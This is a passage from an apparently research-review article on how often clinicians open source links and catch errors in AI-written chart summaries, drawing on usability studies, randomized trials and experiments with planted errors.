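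Missing context can have the same effect. One MedAgentBrief draft described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral drugs were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm if left uncorrected, although independent reviewers later concluded that it posed no risk.

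A link to the single line recording the switch would probably have seemed to confirm the draft. MedAgentBrief's links lead to whole notes, which take longer to check than the highlighted passages in other tools but are more likely to include the reason for a change. The interface that Parambath and colleagues built reduces this drawback of highlighting by keeping the surrounding text visible.

### What ratings reveal about optional clicks

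The hospital reports don't include how often clinicians open the source links. Published rates of how often clinicians rate the summaries are a weak substitute because they vary a great deal. Rating a summary is similar to opening a link in that both are optional clicks that a busy clinician can easily skip.

| Deployment | What clinicians could rate | Rated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout pilot | Answers to queries | 277 of 6,641 | 4.2% |
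| Saint-Luc pilot | Answers | 47 of 815 | 5.8% |
| Saint-Luc, hospital-wide | Messages | 190 of 20,225 | 0.9% |
| MedAgentBrief, drafts used | Drafts at discharge | 88 of 219 | 40.2% |
| MedAgentBrief, drafts not used | Drafts at discharge | 12 of 165 | 7.3% |

Stanford reports that roughly 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback. This is close to the Scout and Saint-Luc figures, but those are shares of answers rather than users. The share of ChatEHR answers with a rating could be far below 5%.

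The rates for MedAgentBrief are higher partly because the hospitalists were a small group in a study and received a feedback form with their daily drafts. Even so, they were more than five times as likely to comment on a draft they had used as on one they hadn't. This could bias the error figures, because if physicians rejected some drafts for being poor and didn't comment on them, the drafts with feedback would look better than the full set.

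Griot and colleagues suggest that Saint-Luc's physicians rated so few answers because they were short of time, did not have to respond, found many answers good enough, and needed extra clicks to fill in the form. All of these reasons also apply to source links. But a rating mainly helps the developers, while a source can help the clinician with the next patient, so a clinician who never rates an answer might still open a source before changing a drug dose. Opening rates could therefore be well above 5%, though the ratings do not rule out a rate below 5%.

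The rate at Saint-Luc fell from 5.8% in the pilot to 0.9%. Griot and colleagues attribute the higher pilot rate to enthusiastic volunteers who knew that the team was watching. The same conditions would probably raise the rate at which clinicians open source links. NYU's clinicians were also volunteers, with a record of taking part in digital projects, and Duke's pilot users had signed consent forms. A hospital that measures link use only in a pilot is therefore likely to overestimate how often its staff will check sources later.

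### The randomized trial at UCLA

The registration for UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool to Reduce Ambulatory Provider Cognitive Task Load* describes a larger trial of 284 outpatient clinicians but does not list the use of source links as an outcome. Half the clinicians receive Epic's summaries for 90 days, and the other half work as usual. The main outcome is how demanding the clinicians find their work. The researchers also plan to examine time spent in the EHR, usability, job satisfaction and patients' experience, and to test whether clinicians who know more about AI adopt the tool more readily.

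Unlike the NYU pilot, the trial has a control group, so UCLA could use its audit logs to check whether clinicians with summaries open fewer notes than similar colleagues without them. If they do, some may be using links to go straight to the right note instead of opening six to find one result, which would be an improvement. Others may be reading the summary and opening no notes at all. The audit log alone would show both as a drop in the number of notes opened.

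## Usability and laboratory studies: which statements clinicians check

Audit logs don't record why a clinician left a note unopened, but researchers in a laboratory study can ask about each answer as the clinician gives it. Verma and colleagues did this with their heart failure summaries, and their results are the best available evidence on which parts of an AI chart summary physicians accept without checking the chart.

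### The Brigham heart failure study

The eight physicians in the study came from Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Five worked in internal medicine and one in cardiology. Each reviewed the same eight patients, all with a history of heart failure.

For each patient, the physicians answered 19 questions that a doctor might have at admission, such as whether the patient had had an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) in the last six months. They had only the EHR for four patients, and for the other four they also had a summary that the language model GPT-4o had written from earlier notes. The researchers gave them up to 30 minutes per patient and asked them to work as accurately and efficiently as they would in practice.

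The physicians recorded the source of every answer. If they had looked at the EHR at any point, even just to confirm the summary, they had to put "EHR". So if they filled in the form correctly, they had not checked the EHR for any answer they credited to the summary alone.

| Subject of the question | Summary alone | EHR consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac procedures | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Dry weight | 82.7% | 17.3% |
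| Valve disease | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| All 19 questions | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Diuretic dosing | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Contraindications to ACE inhibitors | 27.6% | 72.4% |

Dry weight is what a patient weighs without excess fluid. Doctors use it to set the dose of diuretics, drugs that remove the excess. ACE inhibitors are a common treatment for heart failure, but some patients cannot take them, for example because an earlier course damaged their kidneys. Each question had 29 answers, so the percentages mean that physicians relied on the summary alone 24 times for valve disease and 8 times for ACE inhibitors.

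On average, physicians went to the EHR for about six of the 19 questions per patient. Some of those visits were to find information missing from the summary, so they used the EHR to check at most 30.5% of the answers.

### Why physicians went back to the chart for some answers

Risk may contribute to the differences between questions, but it does not fully explain them. A physician could do serious harm by restarting an ACE inhibitor in a patient whose kidneys failed on one, or by getting a diuretic dose wrong. A wrong dry weight can lead to a wrong diuretic dose, yet physicians looked up dry weight no more often than they looked up past procedures.

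Verma and colleagues suggest that physicians find it easier to confirm something a summary mentions than to trust that something it omits is absent. For many patients, the right answer to the question about ACE inhibitors is that the chart records no contraindication. A summary that mentions none might be correct, or the model might have missed one.

The physicians had good reason to be careful, because the model received only a few recent notes of each type and an old drug reaction could have been in a note it never received. After their test in San Diego, Kahl and colleagues also warn that missing information is harder to detect than invented information.

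If this explanation is right, source links would help least with the subject physicians checked most, because a contraindication that the summary omits has no link.

Some of the visits about diuretics probably also happened because the summary lacked information physicians needed. One physician had to remember how to convert an oral dose to an intravenous one and wished the summary had done it. Another asked for the last diuretic dose to stand out more. These physicians may have believed everything the summary said about diuretics and still needed the chart to answer the question.

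Physicians also went back to the EHR when they doubted a summary's accuracy. One found a summary that was "completely wrong in terms of the factual data contained" and became wary of the summaries in general. Another saw "NA" for the type of heart failure in a patient who had the condition, and then used that patient's summary less. Because such doubt lowers reliance on every statement in a summary, it helps explain the overall 30.5% but not the gap between valve disease and ACE inhibitors.

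Physicians may also have checked some answers because they knew where to look, and accepted others because the search would have taken too long. A dry weight can be tedious to find because clinicians often record it only in the text of a note, and one physician praised the summaries for making it easy to find. Another physician sometimes went back to the EHR because its layout was more familiar.

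Of these explanations, the one that best fits the ACE inhibitor result is that physicians find it hard to trust a summary when it indicates that something is absent. The researchers could test this by comparing patients with and without a recorded contraindication. If this is right, physicians should open the EHR less often when the summary names a contraindication.

The result for valve disease is relevant to the San Diego summary that apparently described severe aortic stenosis as moderate. If physicians check the grade of a narrowed valve as often as they checked valve disease in this study, about five in six would accept "moderate" without opening the chart.

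### Accuracy, time and the request for hover references

Physicians were about as accurate when they relied on the summary alone (88.0% of answers correct) as when they drew on the EHR (86.4%). Verma and colleagues also compared whole questionnaires, on which physicians scored 86.7% with a summary available and 88.1% without one. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Checking may still have improved the physicians' accuracy on the questions they looked up, since they chose which answers to check in the EHR and probably chose the harder ones. They were wrong in about 12% of the answers they took from the summary alone (roughly 46 of 383). Some of those mistakes may have come from the summary and others from the physician's reading of it.

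Summaries did not clearly save time either. Physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 minutes without one, a difference that could again be due to chance. They tended to finish sooner when they relied on the summary for more of the questions (rank correlation −0.62, where −1 would mean that every increase in reliance came with a shorter time). The time spent looking things up in the EHR could explain this pattern, but so could differences between patients, since simple histories are easier both to summarize and to review.

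Each summary ended with a list of references, which gave the type and date of each note but were not clickable. Physicians said they valued the references for verification, though one complained of having to "repeatedly scroll to the bottom of the summary" and asked to see the note by hovering over its reference number.

That physician was trying to work out when a dry weight from one note was recorded relative to medications from another. Both facts could be correct and still mislead if the weight dated from before a change in treatment. Clinicians may therefore want to see a source to check its date, even when they don't doubt the statement. Another suggestion was to show who wrote the information, which would help a reader judge how much to trust it.

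### A count of opened links in Norway

The references in the Boston study were not clickable, so it could not measure how often clinicians opened them. A Norwegian study, *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026), counted link clicks. It logged every action that 29 physicians took in DigiTeam, a chart review program. Most of the physicians were early in their careers, and eight were specialists in general practice. They reviewed three real patients with long, complicated histories and wrote a summary and care plan for each.

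DigiTeam's summaries contain links that open the source note beside the text, much like the links in AI summaries. But a physician on the research team wrote most of the summaries, and readers may trust a colleague's text more than a model's. The study measures how physicians use source links in general, and they might click more or less often in AI summaries.

In 87 chart reviews, the physicians clicked 252 links, or 2.9 per review. They also opened 721 notes from the ordinary list for at least five seconds each. Links accounted for only about a quarter of all openings, but many of the other notes were probably background reading for the care plan.

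| Average per review | First patient | Second patient | Third patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links clicked | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Notes opened from the list | 10.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Review time | 33 min 36 s | 19 min 46 s | 19 min 38 s |

Clicks fell sharply from the first patient to the third, even though the third patient's chart was the longest, at 3,050 pages. Shorter reviews explain only part of the drop, because the physicians also clicked fewer links per minute. They all reviewed the patients in the same order, so practice, tiredness and differences between the patients could each have contributed. The physicians probably clicked some early links just to find out what the links did, since their only introduction to DigiTeam was a short video.

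The physicians clicked most often in the summaries of individual health problems, which accounted for 1.7 of the 2.9 clicks per review. They spent more time on a page about the patient's circumstances and wishes but clicked fewer links there. They may have felt more need to verify the history and treatment of a disease than a patient's family situation, or the disease summaries may have had more links. Emén and colleagues do not report the number of links on each page, so their data do not show which explanation is right or what the opening rate per link was.

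### The click-to-inspect test

Parambath and colleagues tested the interface in which every sentence opens its source, which would have let them count clicks per sentence. Their 46 participants, who ranged from medical students to attending physicians, each spent about half an hour on a video call reviewing summaries of two invented charts. One chart described an emergency visit for an ankle injury and the other several years of outpatient care. Participants did not have to check a set number of statements. They explained their reasoning as they read, and a moderator asked why they chose to verify some statements.

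Participants rated the interface highly, with an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. They said they wanted to check selected statements, especially those that were clinically important, unexpected or likely to affect a decision. One participant liked being able to "verify the statements that matter without breaking my reading flow."

This directly supports the idea that clinicians check selectively, but it rests on what participants said. The paper reports no click counts, so it does not show how many sentences the average participant clicked, or whether participants clicked drug doses more often than family histories. Parambath and colleagues recorded every session on video, so they or another team could still count the clicks.

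Any such count would probably be higher than in a clinic, because the participants knew that a moderator was watching them try a new way of checking, and the moderator's questions would have reminded them to use it. Two of the three authors also work for Abstractive Health, whose interface they tested. A test by an outside team would carry more weight, though the affiliation does not invalidate the ratings.

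The study cannot show whether the links helped anyone find an error. The developers had refined the summaries using clinicians' feedback before the test, and they did not measure how quickly or accurately participants verified statements. A clinician could also give the interface the highest rating for ease of use after opening only two links.

### Checking under instruction in the Scout trial

Gao and colleagues told participants to verify the AI's output in their randomized trial of Scout. The 20 participants were physicians, nurses and other clinical staff from seven specialties. Each filled in a template for ten patients they did not know, using Scout for five and the EHR alone for the other five. One template collected information for a tumor board, where specialists meet to plan a patient's cancer treatment.

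Participants timed themselves with a stopwatch. In the Scout cases, they could verify the output through its evidence cards or in the EHR, and they stopped timing when they felt comfortable handing the result over for further action.

The average time per case fell from 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone to 6.03 minutes with Scout, including the time to type a request and wait for the answer. Verification therefore took less time than Scout saved on searching. The trial report does not include the number of evidence cards participants opened, but the average of about six minutes per case limits how thoroughly they could have checked.

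The five Scout outputs that Duke examined by hand had about 37 claims each. If that was typical, participants had just under ten seconds per claim, even if they did nothing else. Nobody could open and carefully read a source for every claim at that speed, so most participants must have checked selectively or very briefly, despite the instruction to verify.

Senior physicians who did not know which tool a participant had used rated work done with Scout 0.84 points higher for completeness on a scale of 0 to 10, and about the same for accuracy and relevance. The raters had chosen the patients and knew their charts, so they were well placed to notice mistakes.

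Participants nevertheless rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout. On a workload questionnaire where higher scores mean worse performance, they averaged 24.9 with Scout and 20.1 without. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who search the chart themselves become familiar with it and feel more confident in the result. They also point out that participants had little training with Scout and may have been unsure how to verify its output. Participants may also have rated themselves worse because they knew they had left many claims unchecked.

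### When review takes as long as writing

A smaller pilot had a less favorable result. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to review 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping up with treatment and monitoring. A physician had to approve each report before it could go to the patient. Charts of the patient's readings appeared beside the sentences they supported, so the physician could compare the two without clicking a link.

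The physicians changed only an estimated 8.3% of the content, and only one report had a safety concern, which was minor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that review still took about as long as writing by hand, because the physicians were responsible for the reports and felt they had to check them completely.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers did not time the reviews. They asked the physicians to rate the time and effort saved on a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 stood for their usual practice of writing reports themselves. The average rating was 4.79, not significantly different from 5, but the three physicians' individual averages ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. The researchers also did not report which sentences were checked, so the claim that the physicians checked everything is an interpretation.

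Even so, AI might plausibly save time in the Scout trial but not in the pilot. Scout took over a long search through unfamiliar charts. The physicians in the pilot had the relevant data on the same page, so AI could save them little searching, and they still had to decide whether the wording was right for the patient.

The consequences of an error also differed. A mistake in the Scout trial would have lowered a study score, while a mistake in a report to a patient would have gone out on the physician's authority. Clinicians who use AI chart summaries at work face both conditions, since the summary saves them a search but they remain responsible for how they use it.

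### What clinicians say they check

Clinicians' own accounts suggest much more checking than these studies observed. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed health professionals at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, who mostly used ChatGPT, said they verified 70.3% of AI outputs line by line. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 67% of medical students and residents who used generative AI said they compared its output with textbooks or other validated sources most of the time or always.

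When they had a summary, the Boston physicians consulted the EHR for at most 30.5% of their answers. The two groups were doing different tasks, so the gap does not prove that the survey respondents exaggerated. A physician who uses ChatGPT to polish a discharge letter may have written the first version and can check the result by reading it. The Boston physicians were answering questions about patients they had probably never met.

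The same distinction applies to ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. General practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* said they had to review and adjust nearly every summary. In an article on epocrates' *Survey* (2026), Mindy Lee, a pediatric endocrinologist at Stanford, said, "I review everything that's generated by the ambient scribe." These clinicians were checking accounts of conversations they had just had, so they could review them from memory without opening a source link.

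The Romanian survey offers some evidence that people read the drafts. Of the 56 regular users, 36 had noticed at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who trusted the output more reported checking less of it, though the correlation was modest (−0.31).

However, clinicians who distrust AI do not necessarily check its output. In the epocrates survey of 519 clinicians, about seven in ten used AI at work, and 89% of those users named lack of trust as a problem. This suggests that many clinicians keep using tools they do not fully trust, but the survey did not measure how often they verified anything.

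*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports interviews with 15 primary care physicians. A Dutch physician with a very sick patient and no idea of the cause asked a language model, which suggested a rare disease. He then looked it up in his guidebook and found that the model was right. Another physician liked not having to search PubMed, a database of medical research, because the AI had already presented the suitable studies. The rare disease suggestion was surprising and a great deal depended on it, which are features that participants in the click-to-inspect test said would make them check.

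Clinicians also complain about gaps that a source link would not fill. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, an analysis of online discussions, describes a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary that listed a patient's medications without the reasons for them, which a link to the prescriptions would not have supplied. For example, the summary did not explain the dose of a seizure drug or mention whether the patient had had a seizure.

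In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (2026), Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they used AI tools to work through complex invented cases. The clinicians tended to scan the output, pick out one detail that confirmed their view, and move on, even though researchers were watching. They were asking the tools for medical advice, so the result may not apply fully to chart summaries.

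A test with academic researchers found a similar gap between attitudes and behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an AI answer with evidence from scholarly papers. The 26 researchers who tested it trusted the AI's answers less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but edited the text about as much with either one. They valued checking individual claims in principle, but did little of it because they lacked time, the software was slow and the interface was complicated.

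### What these studies can predict about a busy clinic

The absolute amount of checking in these studies is a poor guide to everyday practice, partly because some study conditions raise it and others may lower it. Clinicians tend to check more when they are being watched, have been told to verify or are trying a new feature. They may check less when they know that no patient will be harmed or when the references can't be clicked.

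The Boston figure could therefore be too high or too low for a busy clinic. The physicians had up to half an hour per patient and no interruptions, which favored checking. But to confirm an answer, they had to leave the summary and search the EHR. With a link on each statement, they might have checked more answers in the same time.

The differences between topics are more likely to carry over to the clinic. An observer's presence might make physicians check more of everything, but it is unlikely to make them worry about ACE inhibitors and ignore valve disease. When a summary doesn't mention a contraindication, the omission is just as hard to interpret in a clinic as in a study. The exact ranking is less certain because it comes from one disease and 29 answers per question.

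Participants in the Scout trial had clear instructions, no other patients waiting and a link for every claim, but they still did not have time to read every source carefully. Clinicians with a full schedule are unlikely to check summaries of similar length more thoroughly, so a hospital should not assume that they will verify every statement just because its policy requires it.

A hospital could repeat part of the Boston study during normal work. After a random sample of visits, it could ask clinicians which statements in the summary they had looked up and why, then compare their answers with the logs. The questions would have to come without warning, because a clinician who expected them might check more than usual.

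## Experiments with faulty drafts: which errors clinicians catch

A clinician can look up a drug dose and still miss that the summary got it wrong. To measure what clinicians miss, researchers give them AI-written text that contains errors, let them edit or use it, and count the errors that remain. Many researchers plant the errors themselves, so they know how many there are. Others use mistakes that a model made on its own, which are more realistic, but someone has to identify them and may overlook some.

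The count reflects every kind of checking, whether or not the clinician clicked a link. But it gives only the end result, so it can't separate the two factors in the link-checking formula: opening the source and noticing the error.

Suppose a summary describes a patient's aortic stenosis as moderate when the cardiologist recorded it as severe. The clinician may accept the grade without opening the cardiology note, or open the note and miss the word "severe". She may also notice the discrepancy but leave the summary as it is, because she is in a hurry or thinks the grade makes no difference today. All three failures leave the same error in the summary, but they need different remedies.

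### Errors that survive an edit

In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained an error. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four.

A link to the chart would have helped with some of these errors much more than with others.

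| Error in the draft | Where the evidence against it lies | Likely help from a chart link |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medication name | The patient's medication list | Considerable |
| Outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice | Current guidelines, outside the chart | Little |
| Understated urgency of a possible blood clot | The patient's symptoms and medical knowledge | Little |
| Possible diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, treated as a stomach bug | The child's symptoms and medical knowledge | Little |

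Only five of the 20 physicians caught the error involving diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Catching it required them to recognize the symptoms, which they could not have done by checking the chart.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, while seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. So for every error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in. Hospitals therefore can't assume that a physician who edited a draft caught its errors.

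At NYU Langone, resident physicians also edited AI drafts without removing all the errors. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had two hospital course summaries, one written by a physician and one by a language model inside the EHR. Ten residents had ten minutes to review a patient's chart and three minutes to edit, and did not know whether a physician or the model had written each version. Eight hospitalists, who also did not know the origin, then compared the edited versions.

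The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the physicians' drafts. Their edits also altered the meaning of the AI drafts less (2.4% versus 4.9%). The hospitalists rated the edited AI versions as more complete than the edited physician versions, by an average of 3.00 points on a 10-point scale, and about as concise and cohesive. But they also rated the AI versions as having more confabulations, or made-up statements, by 0.98 points on the same scale.

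The AI drafts may have needed less work, so light editing does not prove that the residents were careless. The confabulations they left in are more telling. Small told Becker's Hospital Review that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct, and the article describes the problem as automation bias. But the residents were blinded, so unless they recognized the model's style, they could not have trusted a draft because a machine wrote it. Fluent wording and lack of time are at least as likely to explain the missed errors.

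At the VeriFact pace of 2.4 minutes per statement, three minutes is only enough to check one statement without links. Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, that residents may have missed subtle errors because the chart review was limited to ten minutes and the patients were unfamiliar.

The study's published results compare the drafts only after editing, so they don't show what share of the made-up statements the residents removed. The hospitalists had only ten minutes with each chart, so they may also have missed some.

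### Faulty advice in diagnosis

Several trials have tested how physicians respond to wrong diagnoses from a language model. The setting differs from chart review, but the trials are randomized and some are larger than the studies of drafts.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

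Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered partly faulty advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the cases with faulty advice was probably larger, because the average also includes three cases with sound advice. If the errors didn't affect those three, the loss on the others was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice may have been closer to 40 points. Everyone in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

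Seeing the model's reasoning might help physicians reject a wrong answer, much as seeing a source passage might. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

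Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The results on wrong advice support that conclusion less than the overall accuracy does. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. With the ranked list, they gave its wrong top answer in 80.0% of cases.

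These percentages measure deference imperfectly, because the model made different mistakes in each format, so the groups didn't see the same wrong answers, and because a radiologist can reach a wrong diagnosis without help. Still, the result for the ranked list is a warning for designers of chart summaries. Radiologists followed the model's errors most often in that format, even though it gave alternatives and reasons, which should invite scrutiny.

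Primary care physicians did better in a skin-condition study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that their accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. But the physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Clinicians usually see a chart summary before forming a view, because its purpose is to spare them from reading the chart first.

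The reassuring result may also not apply to summaries because physicians can check a proposed diagnosis against medical knowledge and the picture of the rash, but they cannot spot a wrong valve grade in a summary from medical knowledge alone. Once they open the cardiology note, though, the error should be easier to settle than a disputed diagnosis.

### Unsupported sentences with the source in view

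If clinicians missed errors only because they didn't look at the source, they would correct nearly every error when the source text was in front of them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, provide a small test of this. CARE is software that marks summary sentences the source may not support and source sentences the summary may have left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents, for 75 reviews in total. The documents were either transcripts of medical visits or hospital records. The clinicians read the source and its AI summary, highlighted important content that was missing, and edited the summary. CARE's flags appeared in 37 reviews, chosen at random, and not in the other 38.

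Without flags, the clinicians removed or rewrote only 47% of the unsupported sentences, although they had the source text and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review. With flags, they removed or rewrote 56%.

That nine-point difference is probably noise. The collections that supplied the documents average about one unsupported sentence per summary, so each percentage is based on roughly 40 sentences. The flags don't seem to have caused the difference, because clinicians with CARE edited 51% of the unsupported sentences it had flagged and 58% of those it hadn't.

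The 51% figure is the most instructive. In those cases a colored mark pointed to the sentence and the evidence was available, yet about half of the sentences stayed in the draft. Some reviewers may have ignored the marks, but the effort of finding the source is unlikely to be the main reason. Reviewers must have missed many of the errors, or noticed them and not corrected them.

Some of the sentences counted as errors may not have needed correction. A language model, GPT-5, labeled which sentences were unsupported, and some of its labels are debatable in a published example from the visit transcripts. The doctor tells a patient that the nurse will see him soon. The summary adds that the nurse will review his medications and explain how to take them, and GPT-5 labeled this addition unsupported. A busy clinician could notice it and reasonably leave it in. GPT-5 also labeled an instruction to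 schedule a follow-up appointment as supported, although the doctor never gives that instruction in the transcript.

The 47% could also overstate how many errors the clinicians noticed. One of the three reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would remove unsupported sentences even if that clinician hadn't noticed them. Bedi and colleagues did not record why clinicians changed a sentence, and with only three clinicians, one person's habits can shift the result considerably.

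Results were more encouraging in a radiology pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024). Radiologists working from simulated AI draft reports, some with deliberate errors, did not make significantly more errors than with their usual templates. However, the pilot had only about 30 reports per condition, so it could easily have missed a substantial increase. The task also required checking, because radiologists have to examine the scan to write the report, whereas clinicians reading a chart summary don't have to open the chart.

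Human review can be very effective for some kinds of text. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Review is less likely to work as well for chart summaries, because a language model's errors tend to read smoothly, while misheard words often make a sentence look odd.

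### Catching errors with and without links

A source link can make clinicians more likely to check the evidence because it makes the evidence quicker to reach. If the link highlights the exact passage, it can also help them notice errors. It can do little when a clinician has seen an error and decided to leave it, beyond making the correct wording easy to copy.

One experiment compared how well readers caught errors in summaries of medical notes with and without links, but the readers were patients and other members of the public. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built an interface that shows a summary beside its source note. When the reader points at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note lights up. A phrase with no basis in the note may have no link, which is a sign of a possible error.

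Twenty people completed the test. Each answered four questions about summaries in which GPT-4 had made real mistakes, two with the links and two without. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the reader picked all the right ones. This required noticing that the summary disagreed with the note and working out what was true.

| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
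| Correct answers, faulty summaries | 70% (28 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Average time per question, faulty summaries | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 90% | 75% |

The difference for faulty summaries is far too large to be due to chance. Strict marking does not explain the 12.5% score either, because the same readers got 75% right without links when the summaries had been verified by experts. Readers in both conditions had the source note, so the links must have helped readers find or compare the relevant lines.

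Yet readers were about equally confident in their answers with and without the links. People who had accepted a false statement mostly did not know it. In a clinic, where opening a link is optional, someone who doesn't realize a statement is false has no particular reason to open one.

The effect would probably be smaller for clinicians. They can read a progress note without help, while a lay reader may not connect "rhinopharyngitis" with a sore throat. The questions also directed readers to the part of the summary that contained the mistake, so they mostly didn't have to decide what to check. A typical source note was only 300 words long. In a chart of several thousand pages, a link could save much more searching, but the reader would also have many more statements to choose from.

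Links can also mislead. Physicians who reviewed 159 of the links for Kambhamettu and colleagues found that 129 were completely correct, 18 strayed slightly from the source's meaning and 12 were wrong. Many of the wrong links came from errors in the summary itself. The researchers warn that a link to an unrelated passage may make readers think a statement is better supported than it is.

None of the clinician experiments above compared the same drafts with and without source links. NYU Langone added its links after the residents' study, when it worked with the EHR vendor to connect each statement to the clinical notes. Small told Becker's that the hospital planned a randomized trial comparing note quality and charting time between clinicians with and without the summary tool. Because the trial would test the tool and its links together, it could not show whether the links contributed to any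 improvement in the notes.

To measure the effect of the links, researchers would give clinicians identical summaries with known errors and turn the links on for half of the clinicians. If clinicians catch 35% of errors without links, the researchers would need about 170 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. They would need more in practice because results from the same clinician tend to be similar. The tool would log which sources each clinician opened, and researchers could use a short interview afterward to find out which of the uncorrected errors clinicians had noticed.

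### Errors of omission

Omissions can outnumber all other errors in AI-written notes. Another MedStar study, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found 127 errors in 44 draft notes written by two ambient scribes, and 88 were omissions.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. The paper's best automatic checkers did no better, detecting 24.6% to 36.9%. Clinicians in the CARE study had the source and were told to look for missing content. They highlighted an average of 50.4% of the omissions without flags, but two clinicians found 70% and 63%, while the third found only 20%.

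With CARE's flags, either the software or the clinician marked 79.0% of omissions. But when GPT-5 assessed 70 of the edited summaries, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians apparently added no more of the missing content when flags pointed out more of it.

The clinicians may have had good reasons for what looks like a failure to correct. GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of the flagged sentences as true omissions, so a reviewer who added everything the software flagged would have filled the summary with repetition and unimportant details.

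Ordinary source links do not reveal omissions, but the interface that Kambhamettu and colleagues built also lets readers hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers. They can then check the unhighlighted text for omissions. This is practical for a 300-word note, but in a chart with thousands of pages, nearly everything would be unhighlighted and the clinician would have to read almost the whole chart.

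## How workload and familiarity change checking

Most of the clinicians in the laboratory studies were new to the tool, and many had nothing else to do while they used it. Clinicians on an ordinary ward have other work waiting, may have used the tool for months, and may already know the patient. Each of these conditions probably makes clinicians open the links less often, but they have different effects on how many errors clinicians miss.

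Checking source links takes time from other tasks, so a busy clinician is likely to open fewer of them. She is also likely to catch fewer errors, unless she skips only the checks that matter least.

Familiarity with the tool could either increase or reduce checking. New users click on links to see what they do, as the Norwegian physicians probably did with their first patient. After a few weeks in which the links nearly always confirm the summary, opening another one seems pointless. But a user who finds a serious mistake early on may become warier, and a user who has seen many mistakes may learn where to look for them.

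A clinician who knows the patient can sometimes rely on memory instead of opening the source link, as when a cardiologist remembers the severity grade of a patient's valve disease. A doctor covering the clinic for a day has much more need to check, but is less likely to recognize that something in the summary looks wrong. However, if the disease has worsened since the cardiologist last looked, an outdated grade in the summary will match what she remembers, and she may not notice the error.

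| Condition | Likely effect on links opened | Likely effect on errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier workload | Fewer | Fewer |
| More experience with the tool | Fewer, unless early errors cause distrust | Fewer if users stop looking, more if they learn where errors occur |
| Better knowledge of the patient | Fewer | More, mostly from memory |

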